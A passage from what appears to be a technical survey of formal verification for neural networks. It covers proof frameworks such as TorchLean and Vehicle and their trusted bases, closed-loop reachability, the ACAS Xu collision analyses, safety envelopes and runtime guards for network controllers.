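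The theorem assumes that the test examples are independent of the network and come from the same distribution as future inputs. Leakage violates the first assumption, so static analysis that detects leakage directly helps support the bound. The scaling error in the example network violates the second, because the deployed code produces inputs that the test set never contained.

A proof assistant can't establish the second assumption, because the set of realistic inputs has no exact definition. Developers can state and check narrower properties, for example that at least 20% of the images were taken at night or that every class has 1,000 examples. Someone still has to decide which conditions matter, such as night-time or fog.

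Label correctness is similarly hard to verify. Training error and true error both measure disagreement with the labels, so if the same labelling mistakes occur throughout the data, the bound still holds, but for the mistaken labels. Humbatova and colleagues recorded 13 cases of wrong labels, 12 of them from interviews. A program can check that every label comes from the permitted list, or that two annotators chose the same label. It can't prove that an image labelled "pedestrian" shows a pedestrian without a formal definition of how pedestrians look, and people usually train a network because nobody can write such a definition.

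## Frameworks that join several layers in one proof

The proofs described so far each cover one or two layers, and they apply to different kinds of artifact. A network verifier reads an ONNX file, Certigrad's theorem is about a Lean program, and Volta compares two pieces of GPU code. Combining such results into an end-to-end claim requires showing that the network in one proof is the same as the network in the next.

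The small example network shows how this can fail when every proof is correct. Its first layer multiplies (x1, x2) by the table of weights

1  −1
1   1

and then adds 0 to the first result and −1 to the second. Suppose the solver reads the table row by row, while the deployed program reads it column by column. The program then computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1 − 1).

On the unit square h2 is always 0, so y = 1.5 − x1 − x2, which is −0.5 at the corner (1, 1). The solver proved y > 0 for one network, but even a verified compiler would compile the other. A shape checker wouldn't catch the mismatch because both tables are 2 × 2.

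A proof assistant can prevent this in the way Erbsen proposed for interfaces, by making both proofs refer to the same definition. The assistant combines the network contract with the deployment contract only if f is the same object in both, so nobody has to compare two file formats by eye. However, every layer must be described in the assistant's language, and anything imported still depends on the program that imports it.

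### A network written out in Isabelle

The most direct approach is to define the whole trained network in the proof assistant. Brucker and Stell (2025), in *Formalizing Neural Networks*, do this in Isabelle for feed-forward networks, in which data flows in one direction. Their motive is certification. At the highest assurance levels, standards such as EN 50128 (safety) and Common Criteria (security) require a formal specification of the system, but a trained network has no readable program code to compare with it.

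Brucker and Stell define networks both as a directed graph of neurons, as in textbooks, and as a sequence of layers, as in TensorFlow. The layered model has a version with lists, which suits proofs about a particular network, and one with matrices, which suits general theorems. They proved that the list and matrix versions compute the same function, and that the graph and layered models agree on the networks that both can represent. A user can therefore prove a fact in the most convenient model and carry it over to another.

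An import command reads networks saved by TensorFlow.js, the JavaScript version of TensorFlow, which stores the structure in a text file and the weights in a binary file. In one example, the binary file holds three 32-bit numbers: weights of about −4.73 and −4.61, and a constant of about 2.27. The command turns them into real-number constants in an Isabelle definition, so theorems about it apply to the theoretical network. The importer is ordinary code, and if it read the bytes in the wrong order, the definition would contain the wrong numbers and Isabelle would still accept valid proofs about it.

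The method doesn't scale well. The formalisation's examples are small classifiers, and *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the largest network anyone has verified entirely inside a proof assistant has a few hundred neurons. Solvers handle far larger networks, so the other frameworks use outside programs for at least part of the work.

### TorchLean: one graph with several meanings

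Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so users can run a definition and prove theorems about it. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) uses this to build a library that resembles PyTorch. A user defines a model, trains it, and then proves or checks properties of the same definition.

The type of each tensor includes its shape. A tensor is either a single number or a function that assigns a smaller tensor to each index from 0 to n − 1. A 2 × 3 matrix, for example, assigns a list of three numbers to each of two row indices. Lean rejects a program that passes three numbers to a layer with two inputs. The programmer also has to write any stretching of a tensor explicitly, which prevents the silent broadcasting that gave perfect predictions a loss of 0.5 in an earlier example. These types would still accept the transposed 2 × 2 weights. But TorchLean has only one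 definition of what a linear layer does with its weights, so training and verification can't interpret them differently.

TorchLean translates the model into a computation graph. Each node records an operation, the earlier nodes that supply its inputs, and the shape of its result. Unlike ONNX, TorchLean defines every operation mathematically. The definitions do not specify what kind of number an operation works on, so the same graph has several meanings. The table shows four of them for the example network.

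| Kind of number | Input | Result for y |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.9 |
| 32-bit floating point | the nearest 32-bit numbers | 0.89999986 |
| Intervals | the whole unit square | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| Affine bounds (linear functions of the inputs) | the whole unit square | at least 1 − x1 |

The second row assumes that the program evaluates each formula from left to right. If it adds h1 and h2 first, the result is 0.89999992.

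George and colleagues proved that the interval meaning is sound for a supported set of operations. If every input lies in its stated range, the real value at every node lies in the range TorchLean computes for it. The proof covers the graph node by node, using the fact that each operation's rule gives a correct output range whenever the input ranges are correct. Affine bounds have such proofs for fewer operations.

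32-bit floating-point arithmetic has two definitions. One describes the bits of each number, including infinities and NaN, and Lean can execute it. The other performs each operation on real numbers and then rounds, which makes error bounds much easier to prove. George and colleagues proved that the two agree for basic arithmetic as long as no result overflows or becomes NaN. A theorem about a real device needs the additional hypothesis that the device matches the model, because processors run neither definition and Lean's built-in floating-point numbers rely on compiled code that its proof checker can't examine.

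The translation from program to graph is only partly verified. A theorem shows that the graph gives the same value or the same error as the source program for a fragment of the language that describes forward computation, but not yet for arbitrary TorchLean programs. The graph can't represent loops whose length depends on the data, so a recurrent network has to be unrolled to a fixed length first.

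### A theorem about every gradient

Training code computes gradients by reverse-mode differentiation, also called backpropagation. It runs the graph forwards, then works backwards from the output and passes each node's share of the slope to the nodes that fed it. For a graph G with input x, the central theorem of George and colleagues is

backprop(G, x, s) = (DG(x))ᵀ s.

Here DG(x) is the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input, ᵀ swaps its rows and columns, and s holds the weight given to each output. With a single output and s = 1, the right-hand side is the ordinary gradient.

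At x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.6, both hidden units of the example network are active. Backpropagation starts with 1 at y and passes −1 to each hidden unit. The input x1 enters both units with weight 1, so it receives −1 − 1 = −2. The input x2 enters with weights −1 and 1, so it receives 1 − 1 = 0. These gradients are correct because y = 2.5 − 2·x1 when both units are active. A program that overwrote the first contribution instead of adding the second would return −1 for x1.

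The theorem requires that the shapes in the graph fit together, that the numbers be reals, and that each operation have a proof that its derivative rule is correct. Some operations satisfy the last condition only at certain points. ReLU has no derivative at 0, so for the example network the theorem does not apply on the diagonal x1 = x2, where z1 = 0, or on the line x1 + x2 = 1, where z2 = 0. TorchLean still returns a fixed value there, but it isn't a derivative in the usual sense. In the May 2026 version, the proofs covered convolution, softmax and unmasked attention, but not pooling or a complete GPT-style model.

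Coverage has since grown. *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, TorchLean's November 2026 overview, reports a derivative proof for each of the 166 inputs to operations that take a fixed number of inputs. A script fails if a proof is missing, and the system rejects empty statements such as "the backward rule equals itself". Like Certigrad's proof, these proofs apply only to real-number arithmetic.

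### Checking the work of outside solvers

George and colleagues use an outside program such as α,β-CROWN to search for bounds, rather than try to rebuild in Lean the years of tuning in the best network verifiers. The program writes the bounds to a file, and a checker in Lean recomputes them on the shared graph. For each node, the file gives a range and two linear bounds. It also gives the slope α that the program used for each undecided ReLU, and can mark some ReLUs as always on or always off.

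The checker goes through the nodes in order and rejects the file if any bound is tighter than the one it computes itself. It accepts a ReLU as always off only if the range of its input contains no positive number. For the example network, it would reject a file that contains the bound y ≥ 0.2 on the whole square. This bound is correct, since the minimum of y is 0.5, but a linear relaxation of the whole square gives only y ≥ 0.

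A certificate can get around this by dividing the square in two. If x1 ≤ 0.5, both z1 and z2 lie between −1 and 0.5. The line above each ReLU is then (z + 1)/3, and

y ≥ 1.5 − (2·x1 + 1)/3 ≥ 5/6.

If x1 ≥ 0.5, both lie between −0.5 and 1, the line is (2z + 1)/3, and

y ≥ 1.5 − 4·x1/3 ≥ 1/6.

The checker recomputes both bounds and confirms that the two halves cover the square, which proves y > 0. Marabou's certificates serve the same purpose using multipliers for linear equations.

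The November overview distinguishes running a checker from proving a theorem. The checker's "accepted" output is evidence about one run. A theorem about the network also requires a proof that the checker is sound and a record of the acceptance that Lean's own proof checker has verified.

### Results so far

George and colleagues tried this workflow on 30 problems in the style of VNN-COMP, with networks that classify handwritten digits. A Python script converts the ONNX and VNN-LIB files into a format that Lean can read.

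| Method | Where it runs | Problems proved safe | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Lean | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| CROWN | Lean | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| CROWN with imported slopes | Lean | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| α-CROWN | outside program, CPU | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
| α-CROWN | outside program, GPU | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

The GPU results count as TorchLean results only once the Lean checker has replayed them. Even in the Lean rows, a rounding error could in principle make a bound slightly too tight, because the checker used the processor's 64-bit floating point for speed. As a verifier, TorchLean is far behind the VNN-COMP tools, but its developers aim for clarity about what each answer means rather than speed.

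The first of three case studies is a single-layer linear classifier for 8 × 8 images of digits. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly. For 318 of them, the checker confirmed that changing each input by up to 0.02 could not alter the answer, taking an average of 0.032 milliseconds per image. This property is easy to establish by other means when there is only one linear layer, so the case mainly tests whether the parts of the workflow fit together.

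The second is a neural controller with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must fall as the controlled system moves. After training, a search looks for states where this condition fails, and further training removes them. In a small comparison, this stage took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean's bit-level model of 32-bit arithmetic, roughly 80,000 times as long. The search found possible violations at nine of ten candidate points in PyTorch and seven of ten in TorchLean. TorchLean also proved an upper limit of about 0.187 on the loss over a small region. Since a positive loss marks a possible violation, this limit does not rule out violations there or prove that the controller is stable.

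The third case concerns a network u that approximates the solution of a physical equation, here the viscous Burgers equation for a simple fluid. The quantity to bound is the residual

u_t + u·u_x − ν·u_xx,

which is zero for an exact solution. The subscripts stand for slopes in time and space, and ν is the viscosity. TorchLean computes a range for each term and combines them. Suppose u lies between 0.4 and 0.5, u_x between −0.2 and −0.1, u_t between 0.05 and 0.06, and ν·u_xx between −0.01 and 0.01. The residual then lies between −0.06 and 0.03. A small residual means that the network nearly satisfies the equation. Showing that u is close to the true solution takes a further theorem about the equation itself.

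### What TorchLean leaves to trust

Lean is too slow for serious training, so TorchLean can run the arithmetic on a GPU through foreign calls. Lean declares each function's name and type, but the function itself is compiled C or CUDA code, so Lean's proof checker can check only the declaration. The May 2026 version used its own CUDA kernels. By November, the project had moved its GPU tensor operations to LibTorch, the C++ library behind PyTorch. The proofs don't cover LibTorch's code either.

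The two versions of the documentation, including TorchLean's *GPU and CUDA Boundaries*, give the following trusted base for a claim about a running model:

- Lean's proof checker, and the definitions of the operations and of the property;
- the scripts that import PyTorch, ONNX and VNN-LIB files;
- the translation from program to graph, outside the verified fragment;
- the processor's floating-point arithmetic, including the order in which it adds;
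- the code that passes data between Lean and the GPU and manages the GPU's memory;
- the CUDA kernels or LibTorch, and Nvidia's libraries for matrix products, Fourier transforms and functions such as the exponential;
- the CUDA compiler and its settings, the driver, and the GPU;
- Arb, an outside library that computes guaranteed ranges for functions such as tanh, in proofs that use it.

Tests cover part of this list. They compare GPU results with a CPU reference version, compare gradients with finite-difference estimates, and check that operations meant to be repeatable give the same result each time. Theorems in Lean also show that if the GPU's additions, multiplications, divisions, square roots and fused multiply-adds return the same bits as the model, then the error bounds proved for the model hold for the GPU. For sums, the theorems also assume that the GPU adds in the stated order. Fast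 kernels in which threads add to a shared total as they finish don't meet this assumption.

TorchLean also has a theorem that FlashAttention equals ordinary attention, but in the outline that George and colleagues print, this is true by definition, because the fused operator has the same definition as ordinary attention and ignores the tile sizes. Volta's comparison of real GPU code is much more informative about a FlashAttention kernel. The November version of TorchLean contains a stronger result, which bounds the rounding error of FlashAttention's running softmax in every standard floating-point format. Another theorem bounds the error of a whole transformer block, given limits on its weights and intermediate values. If the hardware behaves as the theorems assume, such bounds could supply the deployment contract's ε, which the proofs of Kuiper kernels leave open.

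### Vehicle: one specification for three tools

Vehicle is a language for stating what a network must do, and it keeps the network outside the proof assistant. Its compiler translates each statement into forms for training, the solver and the proof assistant. Without it, an engineer would have to write the property three times and judge informally whether the versions match.

Let s be the ordinary program around the network f. The function e turns meaningful quantities, such as metres, into the scaled numbers that f accepts, and u turns the output back. Daggitt and colleagues split the proof into three statements:

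1. For every function h: if Φ(h), then Ψ(s(h)).
2. For every network g: if Ξ(g), then Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e).
3. Ξ(f).

Ψ is the safety property of the whole system, Φ is what the system needs from its controller, and Ξ is the same requirement in the network's scaled numbers. The symbol ∘ means the functions run in order from right to left. As before, a proof assistant handles the first statement and a solver handles the third. The second bridges the embedding gap, and Vehicle's compiler handles it by deriving Ξ from Φ.

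### The car in a crosswind, step by step

The example is a car on a straight road, 6 metres wide, in a changing crosswind. The controller receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's distance from the centre line, and returns a change in sideways velocity. Let p be the true distance, v the sideways velocity, w the wind speed and r the latest reading. In one time step, these become

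w′ = w + d, where |d| ≤ 1
p′ = p + v + w′
r′ = p′ + q′, where |q′| ≤ 0.25
v′ = v + c(r′, r).

Here d is the change in the wind, q′ is the sensor's error, and c is the controller. The car must always satisfy |p| ≤ 3. The requirement Φ on the controller is that whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre,

|c(r′, r) + 2r′ − r| < 1.25.

The proof in the proof assistant Agda is by induction over the time steps, and simple arithmetic shows why it works. Suppose that at some moment |p + v + w| < 2 and the car is on the road. After the wind changes by at most 1, the new position satisfies |p′| < 3, so the car is still on the road. Both readings are then within 3.25 metres, and the requirement on the controller applies. Since v + w′ = p′ − p,

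p′ + v′ + w′ = 2p′ − p + c(r′, r) = (c(r′, r) + 2r′ − r) − 2q′ + q,

where q is the error in the previous reading. The part in brackets is smaller than 1.25, and the two sensor errors add at most 0.5 + 0.25. The total is therefore below 2 again, and the argument repeats for the next step. A car that starts in the centre, at rest and without wind, meets the condition at the beginning.

This theorem holds for any sequence of gusts and sensor errors, provided that no gust changes the wind by more than 1 in a single step and no reading is off by more than 0.25. It doesn't limit the total wind speed, which may build up over many steps. A sensor that freezes for one step can violate the second assumption. The model also gives the car exactly the velocity change that the controller requests, and it considers positions only at whole time steps. Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy. The formula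 c = r − 2r′ would satisfy the requirement perfectly, so the network only has to stay within 1.25 of it.

The network receives readings between −4 and 4 metres, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so r′ = 8·x0 − 4 and r = 8·x1 − 4. The limit of 3.25 metres becomes

0.09375 ≤ x0, x1 ≤ 0.90625,

and the requirement on the network's output y becomes

|y + 16·x0 − 8·x1 − 4| < 1.25.

Vehicle splits the search for a violation into two queries for Marabou. In the first, Marabou searches for a point where y + 16·x0 − 8·x1 ≤ 2.75, and in the second, for a point where the same sum is at least 5.25. If neither query has a solution, the network meets its requirement. Users don't have to write or read these numbers. If Marabou finds a violation, Vehicle converts it back into metres.

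For training, Vehicle turns the requirement into a loss that measures how badly the network violates it. In one common translation, the loss for a pair of readings would be the amount by which |c(r′, r) + 2r′ − r| exceeds 1.25, or 0 if it doesn't. Training on this loss makes the network more likely to meet the requirement but doesn't guarantee it, so the solver still has to check the trained network.

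### How the Agda proof uses the solver's answer

Vehicle also writes an Agda file that states the requirement on the controller as a lemma. In this file, the network is a named function without a definition, and a special command calls Vehicle to check whether the lemma holds. Engineers recheck Agda files several times a minute, too often to run Marabou each time, so Vehicle stores Marabou's result with a hash (a short fingerprint) of the network file. If someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the Agda proof fails, which catches the common mistake of keeping an old proof for new weights.

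Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the compiler's translations into losses and solver queries are sound, and that the two correspond. They haven't proved the translation into Agda itself. The trusted base also includes the solver Marabou, the ONNX file reader, and the stored answer. Certificates from Marabou could remove the solver from the trusted base, and the Vehicle team is working towards that.

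Vehicle treats the network as a function on real numbers, but the margin rule could handle rounding in the car example. If Marabou proved the requirement with 1.24 in place of 1.25, the deployed controller could differ from the theoretical one by up to 0.01 without affecting the Agda proof. A tool such as Aster would then have to guarantee that the actual code stays within that bound. Vehicle also inherits Marabou's limits, so it rejects requirements that multiply unknown quantities or mix "for every" with "there exists". Like any verifier, it also needs a written requirement, which most tasks in vision and language lack.

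### Proved gradients for networks of ordinary size

TorchLean and Vehicle have so far produced complete results only for small networks. *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU* (Koonce, 2026) handles much larger networks by proving less about each. The user describes a network in Lean, which produces one graph containing the forward pass, loss, gradient calculation and weight update. The graph is in StableHLO, a format that machine-learning compilers accept, and either XLA or IREE compiles it for the GPU.

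As in TorchLean, the theorems state that the backward calculation of every layer is the correct derivative over the real numbers. Koonce combines them into theorems about whole networks, including the image classifiers ResNet-34, EfficientNet-B0 and ConvNeXt-T and a small vision transformer. Further proofs connect these theorems to the exact graphs used in training, so the theorems apply to the same graphs that the compiler receives. The proofs don't depend on the values of the weights, so the number of parameters hardly matters.

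Using verified gradients did not noticeably reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs, ResNet-34 reached an accuracy of 74.14% and ConvNeXt-T 82.15%. In each of the seven main comparisons, the accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of the same network trained with JAX, a widely used Google library. Another network, MobileNetV4, was about a quarter of a point more accurate than its JAX version.

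The project's trusted base consists of the step from real numbers to 32-bit arithmetic, the code that prints each operation as text, and the compiler with its runtime. The compiler can be tested by comparing its results with another compiler's. Koonce reports in the notes for an earlier release that two small networks trained through IREE and through JAX with XLA gave matching results down to the last digits of 32-bit arithmetic, on both Nvidia and AMD hardware. Two independent compilers are unlikely to share a bug, though both could mishandle something the tests don't exercise.

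As with Certigrad, correct gradients don't guarantee a good network. One demonstration network recognises plant diseases with 99.57% accuracy in laboratory photographs of leaves but 17.80% in photographs taken in fields.

### Comparing the four

None of these frameworks covers the whole stack, and their results don't combine easily. The car theorem is in Agda, TorchLean's graphs are in Lean, Kuiper's GPU kernels are in F*, and Murray's rounding bounds are in Rocq. An engineer who wanted all four for one car would have to define the network in each language and argue on paper that the definitions agree, which a shared definition was meant to avoid. Narrow interfaces make this more manageable, because a person can compare two versions of the car's one-line requirement by eye but needs a program to compare two versions of a full computation graph.

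In the table, "proved" means that a proof assistant accepted a theorem, and "checked" means that a program recomputed or confirmed one particular result. "Assumed" marks what a user must accept to apply the result to a running system.

| Layer | TorchLean | Vehicle | Isabelle | Lean to MLIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing the network file | Structure and types checked; match with the original program assumed | File unchanged since verification: checked; correct reading assumed | Assumed | Printing of the graph assumed |
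| Translating the specification | Import from VNN-LIB assumed | Proved for training and solver; assumed for Agda | Not needed | Not covered |
| Gradients | Proved over the reals | Not covered | Not covered | Proved over the reals; tested against JAX |
| Property of the trained network | Checked, with partly proved rules | Assumed on Marabou's word | Proved for small networks | Not covered |
| Surrounding physical system | Bounds for a Lyapunov condition checked | Proved for the car model | Not covered | Not covered |
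| Rounding | Proved for Lean's model of floating point; match with hardware assumed | Assumed harmless | Assumed harmless | Assumed; tested with two compilers |
| Compiler, GPU code and hardware | Partly tested; assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Partly tested; assumed |

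## Case studies of networks that control physical systems

When a network steers a vehicle, the action contract has to cover a closed loop that may run for hours. A proof about a car, written with the Vehicle tool, covered such a loop for a toy controller. Networks for avoiding aircraft collisions are a harder case, and closed-loop analyses have found collisions that proofs about the networks alone did not rule out.

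### Why one acceptable output is not enough

Suppose a verifier has proved that a controller's output is always within e of the ideal one. If each step of the loop multiplies any existing deviation by λ, the total deviation after n steps can reach

e·(1 + λ + λ² + … + λⁿ⁻¹).

With the same proof about the network, this never exceeds 2e when λ = 0.5 but can reach about 1,164e after 50 steps when λ = 1.1.

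A controller's output can also make a later collision unavoidable without causing one immediately. Suppose a car is approaching another car that is driving at constant speed. If the rear car can brake at B = 5 m/s² and the closing speed is c m/s, it needs c²/(2B) metres to match the front car's speed. Suppose the gap is 40 metres, the closing speed is 15 m/s, and the controller decides once a second. If it accelerates by 1 m/s², the gap after one second is 24.5 metres and the closing speed is 16 m/s. The cars haven't touched, but the rear car now needs 25.6 metres to match the front car's speed, so a collision is unavoidable.

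### Computing every reachable state

Closed-loop reachability extends bound propagation from the network to the physical system. The tool starts with a set of possible initial states and repeats three steps for each control period:

1. It bounds the network's outputs for every state in the current set.
2. It bounds the motion these outputs can cause before the next decision, often by approximating the solution of the differential equations with a polynomial plus an error range.
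3. It checks whether the resulting set touches an unsafe state, and starts the next period from the set it has reached.

If no set touches an unsafe state, the system is safe for as many periods as the tool computed. But the bounds can grow much faster than the true set. For example, a system might move from x to x + u, with a controller that returns u = −0.5x. If x lies between −1 and 1, the next value lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that bounds u separately and adds the two ranges gets −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, its range is about ±58, while the true range is about ±0.001. Practical tools therefore track how u depends on x, and split the initial set when the bounds still grow too fast.

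The yearly ARCH competition compares such tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four of them did on 12 benchmarks. The networks have at most about a thousand neurons, and no benchmark runs for more than 40 seconds. All four tools proved that a car with cruise control keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front starts to brake, for initial speeds that vary by less than 1%.

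A quadrotor with 12 state variables was harder to verify. CORA proved in 33 seconds that the quadrotor reaches its target height and stays there. CROWN-Reach, which builds on α,β-CROWN, divided the initial set into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only with an initial set one hundredth as wide in each direction. No tool solved a spacecraft-docking benchmark in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the target. CORA's bounds grew uncontrollably on that benchmark, although its simulations looked stable. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the lists of solved and unsolved problems hardly changed.

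The way a controller is trained can greatly affect verification time. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds with an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds with one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse a verification result. Three tools proved that a network controller that updates its output every 0.05 seconds brings a pendulum into its target range on time. A fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller updates continuously, and under that assumption the same network fails to do so.

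In another benchmark, VerticalCAS advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot may follow an advisory with different accelerations. The pilot's aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder and is already descending. It must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder for ten seconds.

| Initial descent | Pilot picks the middle acceleration | Pilot picks the one that brings the aircraft closer |
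|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | holds | holds |
| 22.5 ft/s | holds | fails |
| 25.5 ft/s | fails | fails |
| 28.5 ft/s | fails | fails |

At a failure here, the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally, so it is not yet a collision. The last column doesn't quite cover every sequence of choices a pilot could make. The acceleration that looks worst at one step may lead to a better advisory at the next, so a different sequence could be worse overall.

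### ACAS Xu: from single decisions to whole encounters

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a large table. To save memory, engineers compressed the table by a factor of 1,000 into 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. The system selects a network based on the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height. Once a second, it advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict".

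These networks became the standard test for network verifiers. Most of the properties tested concern a single decision. A well-known property requires the network to command a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Verifiers such as Reluplex have proved that most of the networks satisfy it. But the property doesn't restrict which way the aircraft turns, or what the next network commands a second later.

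In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed whole encounters. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that also keeps its speed and carries out each turn exactly and immediately. They checked for collisions only once a second. Real conditions are much harder, so a proof of safety under these assumptions would be a minimum requirement. A collision under them can't be due to pilot or sensor error.

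Their method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they enter the network, and leaves the network's own arithmetic unchanged. Each network then has a finite number of possible inputs, so running it on them can replace a proof about its layers. The search works backwards:

1. It starts from all collision states, in which the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart.
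2. For each of these, it computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. It runs the networks on those earlier states and keeps the ones that produce the command leading to the collision.
4. It repeats this until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range.

If a chain of states reaches back beyond that range, the rounded system can cause a collision from a normal start. Bak and Tran then replay the encounter without rounding. If the collision disappears, they refine the grid and try again.

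With the full range of speeds, Bak and Tran usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft had already moved away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into danger. In another, the command switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to 180°. These angles are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause, which would mean the fault lies partly in the preprocessing.

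Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. They found a collision at 964 feet per second. The proof applies to a system that rounds its inputs to a grid, so the deployed system would have to round them the same way. They suggest that this could suit certification. Because the analysis runs the network itself, it works for any type of layer and includes the network's own rounding errors, provided that the aircraft's computer returns the same commands as the network did in the analysis.

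Random simulation is a weak substitute for formal verification. Bak and Tran found an average of 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million random encounters in which the aircraft were approaching the same height. Even 150 million such encounters produced no collisions with the aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second.

Other analyses make more realistic assumptions about people and sensors but simplify other parts of the problem. One analysis can allow for pilot delay and sensor error, but it used a simpler system called Horizontal CAS and fixed the speeds of both aircraft. It still took 227 hours of processor time.

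### Proving an envelope, then checking the network against it

Reachability gives a guarantee for a limited time, but a car's cruise control has to be safe however long the trip is. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, remove the limit by separating the physics from the network. Differential dynamic logic is a logic for programs that mix computation steps with differential equations. For the car-following example, the safety claim has the form

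init → [(ctrl; plant)*] p > 0.

Here ctrl chooses an acceleration and plant describes the motion until the next choice. The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean that p > 0 holds after every possible run.

The first step is to prove this claim for an envelope, a rule that permits many actions instead of choosing one. For the car above, such a rule always allows full braking. It allows any other acceleration a for T seconds, as long as the cars are still closing at the end, if

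p − c·T − a·T²/2 > (c + a·T)²/(2B).

The left side is the gap after T seconds, and the right side is the distance the car will then need to brake. With a gap of 40 metres, a closing speed of 15 m/s and T = 1, coasting (a = 0) is allowed because 25 > 22.5, while a = 1 is forbidden because 24.5 < 25.6. The proof relies on the invariant p > c²/(2B), which every permitted action preserves. Full braking preserves it because p and c²/(2B) shrink by the same amount. In the example, one second of full braking reduces them from 40 and 22.5 to 27.5 and 10.

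In the second step, a tool called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the permitted actions. The third step is a query about the network N alone:

is there a state (p, c) that satisfies the invariant but for which the rule forbids N(p, c)?

Teuber and colleagues proved that if a sound verifier shows that no such state exists, the safety claim still holds when N replaces ctrl, for any number of decisions. The division of labour resembles Vehicle's, but here time is continuous and the requirement on the network may contain squares and products.

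Ordinary network verifiers accept only linear constraints, so Teuber and colleagues enclose each curve in these requirements between straight-line pieces and pass the resulting linear queries to the verifier nnenum. This can produce false counterexamples in the space between the lines and the curve. But each counterexample belongs to a region where a ReLU network is exactly linear, so an exact solver can check the original curved constraints there, with only the network's few inputs as unknowns.

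The method was applied to networks for vertical collision avoidance, using an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues, including Platzer, had already proved safe. There is one network for each previous advisory, each with 270 ReLUs. The analysis covered eight of these networks for an intruder in level flight.

| Previous advisory | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb; do not descend | safe | about 20 minutes each |
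| Six advisories to climb or descend at a minimum rate | unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 hours each |

The long running times for the unsafe networks include the time spent listing every region that contains a counterexample, up to 49,428 for a single network. In one counterexample, the network reverses earlier advice to climb, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. The "do not climb" network passed only because the exact solver removed false counterexamples.

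The two positive results don't cover "clear of conflict" advisories, and a partial search with climbing or descending intruders found counterexamples for both networks. A safe advisory can also cause the system to use one of the six unsafe networks for the next decision. The trusted base includes nnenum and the solver, which produce no certificates here, and the envelope's model of the aircraft and its pilot.

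Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in wind. The network performed very well on average, but they proved it unsafe in large parts of its input space, where unlikely gusts could make it fail.

### When the sensor is a camera

These methods assume that the controller receives distances and speeds, but a camera delivers pixels, and realistic images have no exact mathematical definition. A perception contract avoids the images altogether. Let s be the true state and ŝ the estimate that a perception network derives from the image. The contract states that

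|ŝ − s| ≤ b for every state and every condition in a stated range.

The rest of the proof then treats the camera and its network as a single sensor with an error of at most b. Vehicle's car proof contains such a bound, 0.25 metres. In the car-following example, coasting left a margin of 25 − 22.5 = 2.5 metres, so if the estimated gap is 40 metres and the closing speed is exact, coasting is safe with b = 2 but not with b = 3.

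Developers usually obtain b by measuring errors on test images, so a claim about every image is based on a sample. If the true rate of violations is q, the chance of seeing none in N independent images is at most exp(−qN). After N images without a violation, one can be 99% confident that q is below 4.6/N. For 10,000 images this limit is 0.046%, which still allows about 17 violations an hour at ten images a second.

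Like any bound from a test set, this one holds only if the test images are independent and come from the same distribution as the images in use. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so 10,000 frames from a few drives provide far less evidence than 10,000 independent images. The controller also affects which images it receives. If it lets the car drift towards the edge of the road, the camera records views that a careful test driver may never have produced.

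The final theorem therefore guarantees that the car is safe only while the contract holds. This works for distances because engineers can measure the true distance with another instrument. It is a separate question whether a concept such as "pedestrian" can be specified at all.

### Guards that replace an unsafe action

A runtime guard checks each action just before the system carries it out. ModelPlex formulas can serve as guards as well as verification queries. In the car example, the guard would check the envelope's rule using the measured gap, the closing speed and the network's proposed acceleration. If the rule holds, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the car brakes fully. The network can then be of any size and needs no proof of its own. The guard is a few lines of arithmetic, so a program verifier is much more likely to succeed on it than on the network.

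The guarantee now depends on everything the guard uses. Suppose it allows the car to coast at a gap of 40 metres.

- If the next check comes one second late, the gap has shrunk to 10 metres and the car needs 22.5.
- If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the car needs about 28 metres after the first second and has 25.
- If the car in front brakes, the assumption of constant speed is false and the rule no longer guarantees anything.

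The guard also needs a safe action to fall back on. For this car, full braking is safe as long as the car starts inside the envelope. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so a guard for collision avoidance has to choose another manoeuvre, and from some positions there may be no safe one left. Teuber and colleagues suggest using their lists of unsafe regions to design fallback controllers.

### What aviation authorities ask for and accept

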